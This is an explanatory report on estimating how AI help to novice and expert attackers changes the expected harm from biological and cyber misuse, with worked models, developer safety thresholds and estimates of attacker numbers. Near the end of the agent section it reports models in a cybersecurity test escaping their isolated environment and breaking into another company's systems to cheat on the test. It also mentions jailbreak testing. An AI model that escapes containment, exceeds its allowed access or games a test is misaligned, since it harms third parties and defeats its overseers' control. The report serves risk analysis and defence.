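# How AI assistance to attackers of different skill levels adds up to expected harm

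## Why the same AI help matters differently for novices and experts

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of AI systems by people who intend harm, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write deceptive emails or a terrorist who asks one for help in a laboratory. Much of the concern about severe misuse centres on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain technical subjects, write software and suggest why an experiment failed. A first-year student and a professor can both get this help, but they benefit from it differently. The resulting damage depends on whether novices or experts gain more, how many of each there are, how many of each would attack, and what each could do if they succeeded.

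### Uplift and baseline skill

Uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with AI and what the same person can achieve with other available tools, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore want every study of harmful uplift to include people who use search engines and ordinary software but no AI. They also want a condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's output.

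Baseline skill is how well a person can do a task without AI. A novice has little or no training in the relevant field, and an expert has professional or doctoral-level experience in it. Both terms are relative to the task, so a virologist is a novice at breaking into a bank's network.

Absolute uplift is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. Relative uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, which allows comparison between studies that score performance differently. A ratio of 1 means that AI changed nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If a person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability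 that deserves the closest scrutiny.

Expected harm is the average damage per year, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is an expected harm of 10 deaths a year.

### How an average misleads

Suppose 10 experts and 10,000 novices each try some attack once. AI raises the experts' success rate from 50% to 60% and the novices' from 0.01% to 0.11%. Suppose also that a successful attack by a novice does 1 unit of damage and a successful attack by an expert does 100.

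| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 10,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 50% | 0.01% |
| Success rate with AI | 60% | 0.11% |
| Absolute uplift | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| Relative uplift | 1.2 | 11 |
| Added expected successes | 1 | 10 |
| Added expected harm, in units | 100 | 10 |

Each expert's absolute uplift was a hundred times a novice's, but the novices' relative uplift was far larger. Neither figure measures the total number of extra attacks or the damage they do. Novices add ten times as many attacks as experts because there are so many more novices, but experts add ten times as much damage. Which group adds more harm depends on how much more damage an expert's attack does than a novice's. If it did exactly ten times as much, the two groups would add the same harm.

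The plain mean of the two groups' absolute uplifts is about 5 points. Applied to all 10,010 people, it would predict more than 500 extra successes, when the true figure is 11. Weighting the mean by group size lowers it to 0.11 points, which gives the correct 11 but hides that one of those successes accounts for most of the added harm. Before AI, the two groups together could expect 6 successes and 501 units of harm. With AI, they can expect 17 successes and 611 units, so the number of successful attacks almost triples while harm rises by about 22%.

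The experts' relative uplift in this example also cannot exceed a ratio of 2, because they already succeed half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that matters for safety, and offer a ratio of 5 as an illustration. By that standard, only the novices' gain would count as large enough to matter, even though the experts account for most of the added harm.

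Novices are hard to measure for a different reason, which is that they rarely succeed. If a trial put 100 novices in each arm, with and without AI, and the true rates were those in the table, it would record no success in either arm nearly nine times out of ten, and so would miss an elevenfold uplift. If one novice in the AI arm did succeed, the measured ratio would usually be infinite, because the arm without AI would usually have no successes even though its true rate was above zero.

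The example also assumes that everyone attacks. If only one novice in a hundred attacked, the novices would add 0.1 expected successes instead of 10.

### Why one model gives different people different uplift

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's path to causing harm as a ladder leading to a gate. The gate is the point where a given harmful outcome becomes feasible for that actor, and the rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials, access and people. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI adds a few more. Whether those matter depends on which ones were missing. For example, a model that explains how to enrich uranium leaves an ordinary person barely closer to a bomb, because they still have no centrifuges, but it could matter more to a state with a civilian nuclear industry, which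 may have lacked only that knowledge.

The height of the gate measures how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. It is close to what other writers call a skill threshold, the level of ability that a given attack requires. Help matters most to people just below the threshold, because people well above it don't need the help and people far below it still fail. The same advice can therefore be useless to a beginner, decisive for a graduate student and a small convenience to a specialist. In real attacks, nobody goes from certain failure to certain success at a single skill level, and the small probabilities in the table above are one way to allow for that.

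### Widening the pool and raising the ceiling

AI can add to expected harm by increasing the number of people able to carry out attacks that are already possible, or by raising the ceiling of harm, which means enabling more damaging attacks than the most skilled attackers could carry out before. This distinction comes from biosecurity. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models would mostly lower the barriers to misuse, while biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents, would mostly raise the ceiling of harm.

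Sandbrink argued that language models, unlike search engines, can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it at the reader's level and point out things the reader did not know to ask about. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Sandbrink expected that chatbots would largely be unable to supply hand skills, at least until laboratory robots take them over, but that they might supply knowledge scattered across several specialties and undocumented tweaks that a practitioner could put into words. If AI makes an attack look more achievable, more people may also try it, which raises the attempt rate (the share of people at a given skill level who try an attack in a year) whether or not the help is any good.

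Sandbrink's historical cases include Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological weapons efforts failed. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but, by one account, still misunderstood a basic fact about the agent the cult was trying to produce. A chatbot could have corrected that misunderstanding when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023. So some of the people a language model helps past a barrier may be trained scientists working slightly outside their field. They are much rarer than true beginners and start much closer to the threshold.

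Sandbrink expected biological design tools to help experts instead. He worried that the tools might allow pathogens worse than anything nature produces, and that they might make biological weapons more attractive to states. The United States left the biological weapons it developed during the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not store well and might have harmed its own troops. More predictable weapons that were easier to aim would remove some of that reluctance. So among experts too, AI could change how many actors attempt an attack as well as how well they do.

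Sandbrink put the two effects into a two-by-two grid. With neither tool, few people can obtain biological agents and few actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone spread existing capabilities to more people, and design tools alone raise the ceiling on harm. With both, more people can reach that higher ceiling. Sandbrink called most of this speculative at the time, and expected the distinction between the tools to blur because language models might become an easy way to operate design tools, or might themselves become the best design tools.

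In cybersecurity, that blurring is already well advanced. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model broadly two days later. Such a model pushes up the ceiling on what attackers can do. It also weakens the link between the user's skill and the result, because someone who only has to state a goal needs little skill. In practice, limits on access keep the two effects separate. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and it trained the model to refuse harmful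 requests. In the company's jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor.

The 2023 split by type of tool survives in part for biology and hardly at all for cyber. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, covers language models, protein and genome models, AI agents and automated laboratories together, and cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. But the most striking recent result in biological design still required expert researchers, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. In that work, which CSIS describes, researchers used genome models to generate thousands of candidate viruses of a kind that infects only bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. The split between the two effects holds up better than the split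 by tool, because it does not depend on which tool causes them.

### Two thresholds in the developers' frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would require them to add protections. Two of these frameworks include a distinction similar to Sandbrink's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is at the High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It is at the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to equipment, it can make a regulated or novel threat from start to finish without human intervention. The stated risk at High is that known kinds of attack become likelier and more frequent, because more people can carry them out, while at Critical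 it is a new kind of threat that could kill millions. High requires safeguards before release. Critical requires them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. OpenAI was still applying the thresholds from this April 2025 version when it classified Astra in September 2026, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says a revision is on the way.

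Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. A model crosses the first threshold, for non-novel weapons, if it significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the second, for novel weapons, which Anthropic (2026) revised in May, if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the policy's notes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon would have to threaten consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

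On a close reading, Anthropic's second threshold is also about how many people can reach the ceiling. A few hundred people already can, and the fear is that a model could substitute for them. That would widen the pool at the very top of the skill distribution (the number of people at each level of baseline skill). OpenAI's wording, which describes an expert who develops something new, is closer to raising the ceiling in the strict sense.

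OpenAI and Anthropic both use "novice" to mean someone with some technical training. OpenAI defines one as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's example is a science or engineering graduate. Both groups are much smaller than the general public and better able to use advice. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons measures against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model could therefore meet either standard while adding little to what people can already do with last year's models.

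Google also uses capability levels, but they rank capabilities by how seriously Google treats them, so they do not map onto novice and expert the way the other two companies' thresholds do. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its critical capability levels for the threats that need the strictest governance. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, added "tracked" capability levels in certain domains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

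Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a biological threshold for a model that makes experts moderately better at a known attack, the case that accounted for most of the damage in the table for the two-group example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, puts "minor uplift" to experts in the lowest of its three tiers. This gap may be narrower in practice, because safeguards that a company adds because of novices also hinder experts. The same document defines a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But expected harm adds up over incidents, so a thousand small attacks by novices could do more harm in total than one large attack without meeting that definition.

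### Grading cyber operations

OpenAI's cyber thresholds say less about the user's skill and more about what the model can automate. For the attackers themselves, much of the cyber literature uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which introduced it in 2024 in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. It has five operational capacity tiers:

- OC1: amateur attempts
- OC2: opportunistic efforts by professional hackers
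- OC3: the work of cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

The tiers grade a whole operation, including the people, time, money and prior access behind it, so they only partly reflect personal skill. A gifted hacker working alone for a weekend may manage only a low-tier operation, and a novice with a capable AI agent might manage one above OC1.

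## How expected harm is summed over skill levels

Four quantities determine how much harm the people at one skill level can be expected to do in a year. If s stands for the level of baseline skill, they are:

- n(s), the number of people at that level
- a(s), their yearly attempt rate
- p(s), the probability that an attempt succeeds
- h(s), the average damage from a success

The product of all four is the expected harm from that level. If 2,000 people stand at some level, one in 1,000 of them tries in a year, 10% of attempts succeed and each success does 50 units of damage, that level contributes 10 units a year. Total expected harm H is the sum over all levels:

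H = Σ n(s) × a(s) × p(s) × h(s)

If skill varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral, H = ∫ n(s) a(s) p(s) h(s) ds, where n(s) ds is the number of people in a narrow band of skill.

Tests of AI models mostly provide evidence about p(s). Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that many cyber benchmarks use a completed task as direct evidence of risk, when risk also depends on how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage they would do with it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use nearly the same factors as the formula above, but split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. AI can change the two separately, by leading more people to attack and by letting each attacker work faster.

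The formula treats skill as a single number, which is only reasonable for one kind of attack at a time. It also assumes that the harms from separate attacks can be added together. That might not be true if defenders fix a weakness after its first use, or if several attackers hit the same target.

### Separating the newly able from the already able

AI can change every factor except the number of people at each level of baseline skill, because baseline skill is by definition skill without AI. With a prime (′) marking the values with AI, the change in expected harm is:

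ΔH = Σ n(s) × [a′(s) p′(s) h′(s) − a(s) p(s) h(s)]

To see where the change comes from, read p(s) as the share of people at level s who can carry out the attack, and assume that AI makes nobody less able. The change then splits into two parts:

- from newly able people: Σ n(s) × a′(s) × [p′(s) − p(s)] × h′(s)
- from people already able: Σ n(s) × p(s) × [a′(s) h′(s) − a(s) h(s)]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people at one skill level, AI raises the share who are able to carry out an attack from 10% to 15%, the share of those able people who attempt one from 1% to 2%, and the damage per successful attack from 10 units to 12. Expected harm rises from 10 units to 36. Of the extra 26 units, 12 come from people who are newly able to attack, and 14 come from people who were already able and now attack more often and do more damage.

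If the attempt rate and the damage had stayed the same, the newly able would have added only 5 units. The other 7 exist because several factors rose together. The formula above assigns all 7 to the newly able, but another analyst could reasonably divide them differently.

Widening the pool is the first part, and raising the ceiling appears as a larger h′(s) among the most skilled. A newly able person can already be an expert, as was the case for one of the 11 extra successes in the earlier two-group example.

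### Why multiplying averages goes wrong

A tempting shortcut is to multiply the number of people by the average attempt rate, the average success rate and the average damage. This gives the right answer if the factors are unrelated to each other. It can fail badly if they rise or fall together with skill, as in this invented population of 100,000:

| | Less skilled | Highly skilled | Average person |
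|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 99,000 | 1,000 | |
| Attempt rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 50% | 0.599% |
| Damage per success, in units | 1 | 100 | 1.99 |
| Expected harm, in units | 0.99 | 500 | |

The true total is about 501 units. Multiplying the averages gives about 12, which is 42 times too low because the people who usually succeed also do the most damage.

Multiplying the averages can also overstate the total. Suppose only one highly skilled person in 10,000 attacks in a year, perhaps because such people have good jobs and much to lose. The true total falls to about 6 units, while the product of the averages barely changes and is now twice the true total.

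The fix is to average each factor over the people who reach that stage, so the success rate is averaged over those who attempt an attack and the damage over those who succeed. In the table, this gives an average damage per success of about 84 units, not 1.99. Past incidents provide this kind of average, but only for people who could succeed before AI. Multiplying the number of extra attacks AI makes possible by the historical damage per attack would therefore overstate the harm if the new attackers were less destructive than earlier ones.

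Summing over skill levels avoids the problem if the levels are narrow enough. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses three groups defined by education. Murray and colleagues build a separate model for each scenario, with its own type of attacker, target and method. They acknowledge that more people might attack as the chance of success rises, but they leave this link out of their models and do not measure how the two vary together. This omission would tend to understate the effect of AI, since a tool that made success more likely would also draw in attackers.

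### Attacks with several steps

The same error can occur inside p(s), because most attacks take several steps and one person's skill affects all of them. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of a population completes each step 90% of the time while the other half does so 10% of the time. The skilled half completes all five steps 59% of the time and the other half almost never does, so the average chance of success is about 30%. Using the average rate of 50% for each step would give only 3%. Murray and colleagues account for this by modeling the attacker's skill as a common cause of success at every step.

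The number of steps also affects who is likely to be behind an attack. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models biological risk as a chain of steps. It assumes that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with their power along an S-shaped curve, and that power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and a few very strong ones. If an event occurred in this model, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though there are so few of them. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

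Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing a step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

If AI completed one step of a four-step attack for everybody, the weak actors' successes would rise tenfold and the strong actors' by about 11%. The weak actors' share of all successes would grow from a small minority to a majority.

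That calculation depends on the steps being equally hard. If one step is much harder than the rest, help with the others achieves little. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that this happened with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Language models can write such emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, though they acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools.

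### A single threshold

The effect of uplift on the number of people who can carry out an attack is easiest to see if success depends only on whether a person's skill reaches a threshold T.

Let N be the size of the population and F(x) the share of people whose skill is below x, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution. Without AI, the number of able people is N[1 − F(T)]. Now suppose AI adds the same amount u to everyone's skill. A person with baseline skill s is able if s + u is at least T, which is the same as saying that s is at least T − u. So the number of able people becomes N[1 − F(T − u)], and the newly able number:

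N[F(T) − F(T − u)]

These are the people who stood less than u below the threshold.

In this example, the skill of 1,000,000 people follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. T is 3, so the attack requires skill three standard deviations above average.

| Uplift u | People able | Newly able |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,350 | 0 |
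| 0.5 | 6,210 | 4,860 |
| 1 | 22,750 | 21,400 |

An uplift of 1 multiplies the number of able people by about 17. The second half-point adds more than three times as many people as the first, because more people have skill levels nearer the middle of the curve. If one able person in 10,000 attacked each year, the expected number of attacks would rise from about one every seven years to more than two a year.

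The attempt rate might change, however. The original 1,350 include people who spent years acquiring the skill, and most people who do that have other uses for it. The newcomers differ from them in ways the skill curve doesn't show.

The table also gives a break-even point between making more people able to attack and making already able people more dangerous. At u = 1, there are almost 16 newly able people for every one who was already able. If all of them attack at the same rate and each newcomer's success does 1 unit of damage, the already able would have to do about 16 more units per success to add as much harm. Criminals who were doing 20 units would have to do about 36. At u = 0.5, they would need to do only 3.6 more units.

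### Capability percentiles in cyber risk analysis

Cyber risk analysts were comparing attackers' capability with the strength of defences long before chatbots became a concern. Their method, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), estimates how often an organisation will suffer losses and how large they will be. The Open Group, a consortium that develops technology standards, sets out the method in its *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* (2021). It first published the taxonomy in 2009.

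FAIR ranks attackers by percentile. An attacker at the 99th percentile of "threat capability" has more skill, time and resources than 99% of potential attackers. FAIR rates the strength of a defence on the same scale, by the percentile of attackers it can be expected to resist. In the standard's example, a password might resist attackers up to the 80th percentile but be attacked by a group whose members are around the 90th.

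The companion document, The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* (2021), turns this into a probability:

Vulnerability = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

Vulnerability here means the chance that an attempt causes a loss, so it corresponds to p(s). The analyst gives one range for the attacker and another for the defences, and a computer draws thousands of random pairs and counts how often the attacker's value is higher. For instance, if attackers were spread evenly between the 70th and 95th percentiles, and defences evenly between the 80th and 90th, 40% of attempts would succeed. This replaces the single threshold T with a range of thresholds, which is more realistic because some bank accounts have better passwords than others.

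FAIR assumes that its risk factors are independent, so using it can lead to the same error as multiplying averages. To avoid this, The Open Group recommends analysing groups of attackers as separate scenarios if they differ significantly in capability, method or how often they attack. Adding up the results gives a rough sum over skill levels.

If AI raises every attacker's skill by the same amount, nobody's rank changes, so every threat capability percentile stays the same. The uplift has to appear as lower percentile ratings for defences, and an analyst who kept last year's ratings for firewalls and passwords would miss it. In the threshold example, a defence that requires skill of 3 resists all but the top 0.135% of attackers when none of them has AI, which puts it at about the 99.9th percentile. An uplift of 1 lowers the same defence to about the 97.7th. The Open Group compares resistance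 strength to the rating of a rope, which stays the same whatever weight hangs from it, but concedes that security controls have no equally well-defined scale of force.

### Uniform and gap-closing uplift

An AI model that supplies information is least useful to people who already have it, so the danger of the information depends partly on who is likely to misuse it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) argues that publicising an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely misusers are a few sophisticated people, who probably know it already, but can be risky if they are numerous and unsophisticated.

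In one simple form of skill-levelling, the AI has a skill level L and closes a fixed share c of the gap between the user's skill s and L, so its help shrinks as the user's skill rises. A user below L moves up to s + c(L − s), and a user already above L stays at s.

Suppose that, for the same million people and threshold of 3, an AI at level 4 closes 20% of the gap between each person's level and its own. The average person goes from 0 to 0.8, so the average gain is 0.8. If everyone gained exactly 0.8, about 13,900 people would reach the threshold. Closing 20% of each gap gets only about 2,980 people there, because they have to start at 2.75 or higher. At 2.75, the gap is 1.25, and a fifth of that is the 0.25 needed to reach 3. Most of the help goes to people who improve a great deal but remain far below the threshold.

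If the AI's own level is 2.8, it makes no extra people able, however much it narrows the gap between their level and its own, because 2.8 is below the threshold. Even if it brought everyone up to its own level, an average gain of 2.8, the number able would stay at 1,350.

The table compares these cases with two others that have the same average gain. In one, the gain grows with skill, from 0.8 for an average person to 1.2 for someone at level 2. In the other, one person in five at every baseline skill level gains 4 points and the rest gain nothing. That could happen if only some people learned to use the tool well.

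| How the average gain of 0.8 is spread | People able | Newly able |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.8 | 13,900 | 12,550 |
| AI at level 4 closes 20% of the gap | 2,980 | 1,630 |
| AI at level 2.8 closes 29% of the gap | 1,350 | 0 |
| The gain grows with skill | 33,400 | 32,000 |
| One person in five gains 4 | 169,300 | 168,000 |

If a trial reported only the average gain, the number of newly able people could therefore be anywhere from zero to 168,000. To narrow that range, researchers would need to measure the gain among people not far below the threshold, and how much it varied between people of similar skill.

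The table also shows why a skill-levelling result is not reassuring by itself. With the AI at level 4, 22,750 people would be able if it closed half of the gap instead of a fifth. Closing three-quarters would raise that to half the population, and closing the whole gap would raise it to everyone. With the AI at 2.8, none of these changes would make anyone else able. A series of models below the threshold could therefore leave the number of able people almost unchanged, and the next model could cross the threshold and raise the number enormously.

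### When an agent does the whole task

Closing the whole gap amounts to the AI doing the work. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task itself, using software tools, with little or no human help. If an agent succeeds at an attack with probability q, and each person chooses whichever is better, their own efforts or the agent's, then the probability of success becomes:

p′(s) = max[p(s), q]

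Everyone whose own chance of success is below q moves up to q, and everyone else's chance stays the same. If q is higher than anyone's own chance, the sum reduces to q × Σ n(s) a′(s) h′(s), and skill no longer affects the chance of success.

In the earlier group of 10 experts and 10,000 novices, expected harm without AI was 501 units. An agent with a 20% success rate doesn't help the experts, who already succeed half the time, but it raises the novices' expected successes from 1 to 2,000. Expected harm rises to 2,500 units if each novice success still does 1 unit of damage, and to 200,500 units if the agent does an expert's 100 units of damage whoever starts it.

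Which of those is closer to the truth depends on what limits the damage. An AI agent might break into a company's network equally well for anyone, but collecting a large ransom could still require a criminal organisation that can negotiate and launder money.

Once skill stops mattering, expected harm depends on other differences between people, such as whether they have access to the agent. If only one novice in a hundred could get the agent, the novices' expected successes would fall from 2,000 to about 21. Controls on who can use a model, and safeguards that make it refuse, therefore prevent more harm in this case than when the user's skill limits success.

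Money matters because it pays for repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The tries often won't be independent, since whatever blocked the first may block the rest.

Intent affects expected harm through the attempt rate, which an AI agent may raise. In FAIR, whether someone attacks depends on how valuable the target looks, how much effort the attack seems to need and how likely the attacker is to be caught. An agent reduces the effort. Needing years of training deters people whose anger or greed is short-lived, but it would no longer deter them if an agent could do the work in an afternoon.

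Taking the larger probability is an approximation. An expert working with an agent may do better than either would alone, which would restore some of the value of skill. A novice may give the agent poor instructions or stop it at the wrong moment, and so do worse than the agent would alone.

Cyberattacks are closer to this limit than biological ones because they need no materials or manual skills. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. CSIS describes the models as having completed many of the steps toward a cyberattack by themselves. Because no human attacker contributed any skill, a sum over human skill levels doesn't cover incidents like this, and they need a separate term.

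### How much depends on the tail

For hard attacks, nearly all the people who affect expected harm are in the upper tail of the skill distribution, where there are few people to measure. Small errors in placing the threshold there can change the estimate greatly. If the true threshold in the million-person example were 3.5 instead of 3, only 233 people could carry out the attack without AI, not 1,350, and an uplift of 1 would add about 6,000 people instead of 21,400.

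The shape of the curve matters even when its average and spread are known exactly. The logistic distribution is another bell-shaped curve, similar to the normal in the middle but with more people at the extremes. Give both an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the normal has 68% of people within one standard deviation of the average, against 72% for the logistic. Further out, they diverge:

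| | Normal | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 3: able without AI | 1,350 | 4,310 |
| Threshold 3: newly able with u = 1 | 21,400 | 21,600 |
| Threshold 5: able without AI | 0.3 | 115 |
| Threshold 5: newly able with u = 1 | 31 | 591 |

At a threshold of 3, the two curves give almost the same number of people whom AI makes able, but their estimates of how many were already able differ by a factor of three. So an analyst using one curve would report a 17-fold increase, and an analyst using the other would report a 6-fold increase. At a threshold of 5, the estimates differ by a factor of 19 for the people AI adds and about 400 for those already able.

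An ordinary study could not show which curve is right. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain, on average, 0.1 people above level 5 under the logistic curve and far fewer under the normal curve, so the study would almost certainly find nobody either way. Real estimates of the number of capable people are therefore wide. Righetti's 90% interval for one biological threat runs from 23,000 to 405,000 people before any help from AI.

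The tail matters even more if damage rises with skill. Suppose everyone attacked and succeeded at the same rate, but damage rose tenfold with each standard deviation of skill. If skill were normally distributed, people about 2.3 standard deviations above average would contribute the most harm. If damage rose a hundredfold instead, the largest contribution would come from people about 4.6 standard deviations above average, a level that about two people in a million reach. The estimate would then depend on what a few people chose to do.

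With the logistic curve, even the tenfold rise makes the total infinite unless damage or skill is capped. Far out in the tail, the number of people falls only about sixfold with each standard deviation, so each further step up the scale adds more harm than the last. With a cap, the answer depends almost entirely on where the analyst puts it.

Murray and colleagues face a version of this problem. They ask experts for a best guess and a range for each factor, but the ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. They expect this to understate total risk if a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling such events separately.

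## How the number of potential attackers at each skill level is estimated

Calculating expected harm requires the number of potential attackers at each skill level, their success rate and their attempt rate. No register of potential attackers exists, so their number has to be estimated. Righetti estimated all three quantities for one biological scenario, in which a person acting alone or with a few others makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. The estimates combine degree statistics, records of past plots and a good deal of judgement. Researchers who study hackers have measured skill more directly, but their work does not provide a comparable count of potential attackers.

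### Head counts from degree statistics

Righetti sorts people into wet-lab biology PhDs, whose doctorates involved laboratory work; people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM); and everyone else. The PhDs are the experts, and most people in the other two groups are novices. Righetti starts with the United States because it has good data on degrees, then scales the numbers up to the world.

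| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in one US year group | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective number of year groups | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share with enough money | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| World total as a multiple of the US | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Final estimate | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| 90% range | 40,000–400,000 | 10–40 million | 100–400 million |

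A working life from 20 to 64 spans 45 year groups. The effective number is lower for graduates because universities awarded far fewer of these degrees in the late 1970s, and because laboratory skills fade or go out of date. The money row is the share of people who could pay for equipment costing between $10,000 and $100,000. Graduates are richer than average, but terrorists tend to be young, and young people have less money. The world multiplier is small because the United States has about 4% of the world's people but a much larger share of its scientists and wealth.

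Righetti settled on 150,000 PhDs after comparing that figure with private estimates that readers cannot check. The figure also depends on who counts as relevant. American universities award about 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and related fields, and Righetti includes roughly 30% of them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt used a stricter test of who already has the skills and put the number at a little over 500 a year. Righetti compensates for the broader definition by assuming a lower success rate, so the head count and the success rate need to be considered together.

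On these figures, there are about 130 people with STEM bachelor's degrees for every PhD. A one-percentage-point increase in the success rate of the bachelor's group corresponds to 200,000 people, which is more than the total number of PhDs.

### Success rates in and out of the laboratory

Righetti's laboratory success rate is the share of a group who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza, given a working laboratory and no interference from the police. The best guesses are 20% for people with PhDs (90% range 5% to 50%), 1% for people with STEM bachelor's degrees (0.1% to 4%) and 0.05% for everyone else (0.005% to 0.2%).

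Biologists disagree about these success rates even more than the ranges suggest. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well non-experts do such work, so the rates rest on indirect evidence. The only explicit estimate then available, published by Rose and colleagues in 2024, drew on the views of 12 experts, who gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. A later survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for people with STEM bachelor's degrees, though individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

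Righetti also used error rates from other technical work as a check. If a procedure has 100 routine actions and an expert gets each one wrong 2% of the time, the expert completes it without error 13% of the time. A novice who makes four times as many errors does so only 0.02% of the time. A fourfold gap in error rates therefore becomes a more than 500-fold gap in success rates, so a modest mistake about the error rate would greatly change the result. The calculation also understates success rates because it treats errors as independent and allows no second tries.

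An attacker who succeeds in the laboratory could still fail elsewhere, for example by alerting a supplier or the police. Righetti puts the chance of getting past these obstacles at about 65% for PhDs and 26% for the others. These rates apply only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, since they are probably more capable than the rest of their group. The discussion gives 50% for novices, but the calculation uses 26%, and the summary tables mislabel the success rates as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Multiplying the main figures gives roughly 20,000 PhDs, 52,000 people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 26,000 people from the rest of the population who would be able to succeed.

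### How long people keep trying

Someone who works at a problem for a year is more likely to solve it than someone who stops after a month. Righetti therefore estimates how quickly would-be attackers give up, and concludes that roughly half quit each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 1/t would still be trying after t months, so about a third would put in three months, a sixth would put in six and a twelfth would put in a year.

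Some of the evidence comes from Rose Hadshar's estimates, based on public reports, of how long past plots lasted. Of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 46% lasted at least three months and 8% at least two years. Police cut many of them short, so the plotters may have been willing to continue for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely leave any record, so the sample may overstate how persistent potential attackers are. Righetti also compared the curve with drop-out rates for diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses, which are broadly similar but are weak evidence about terrorists.

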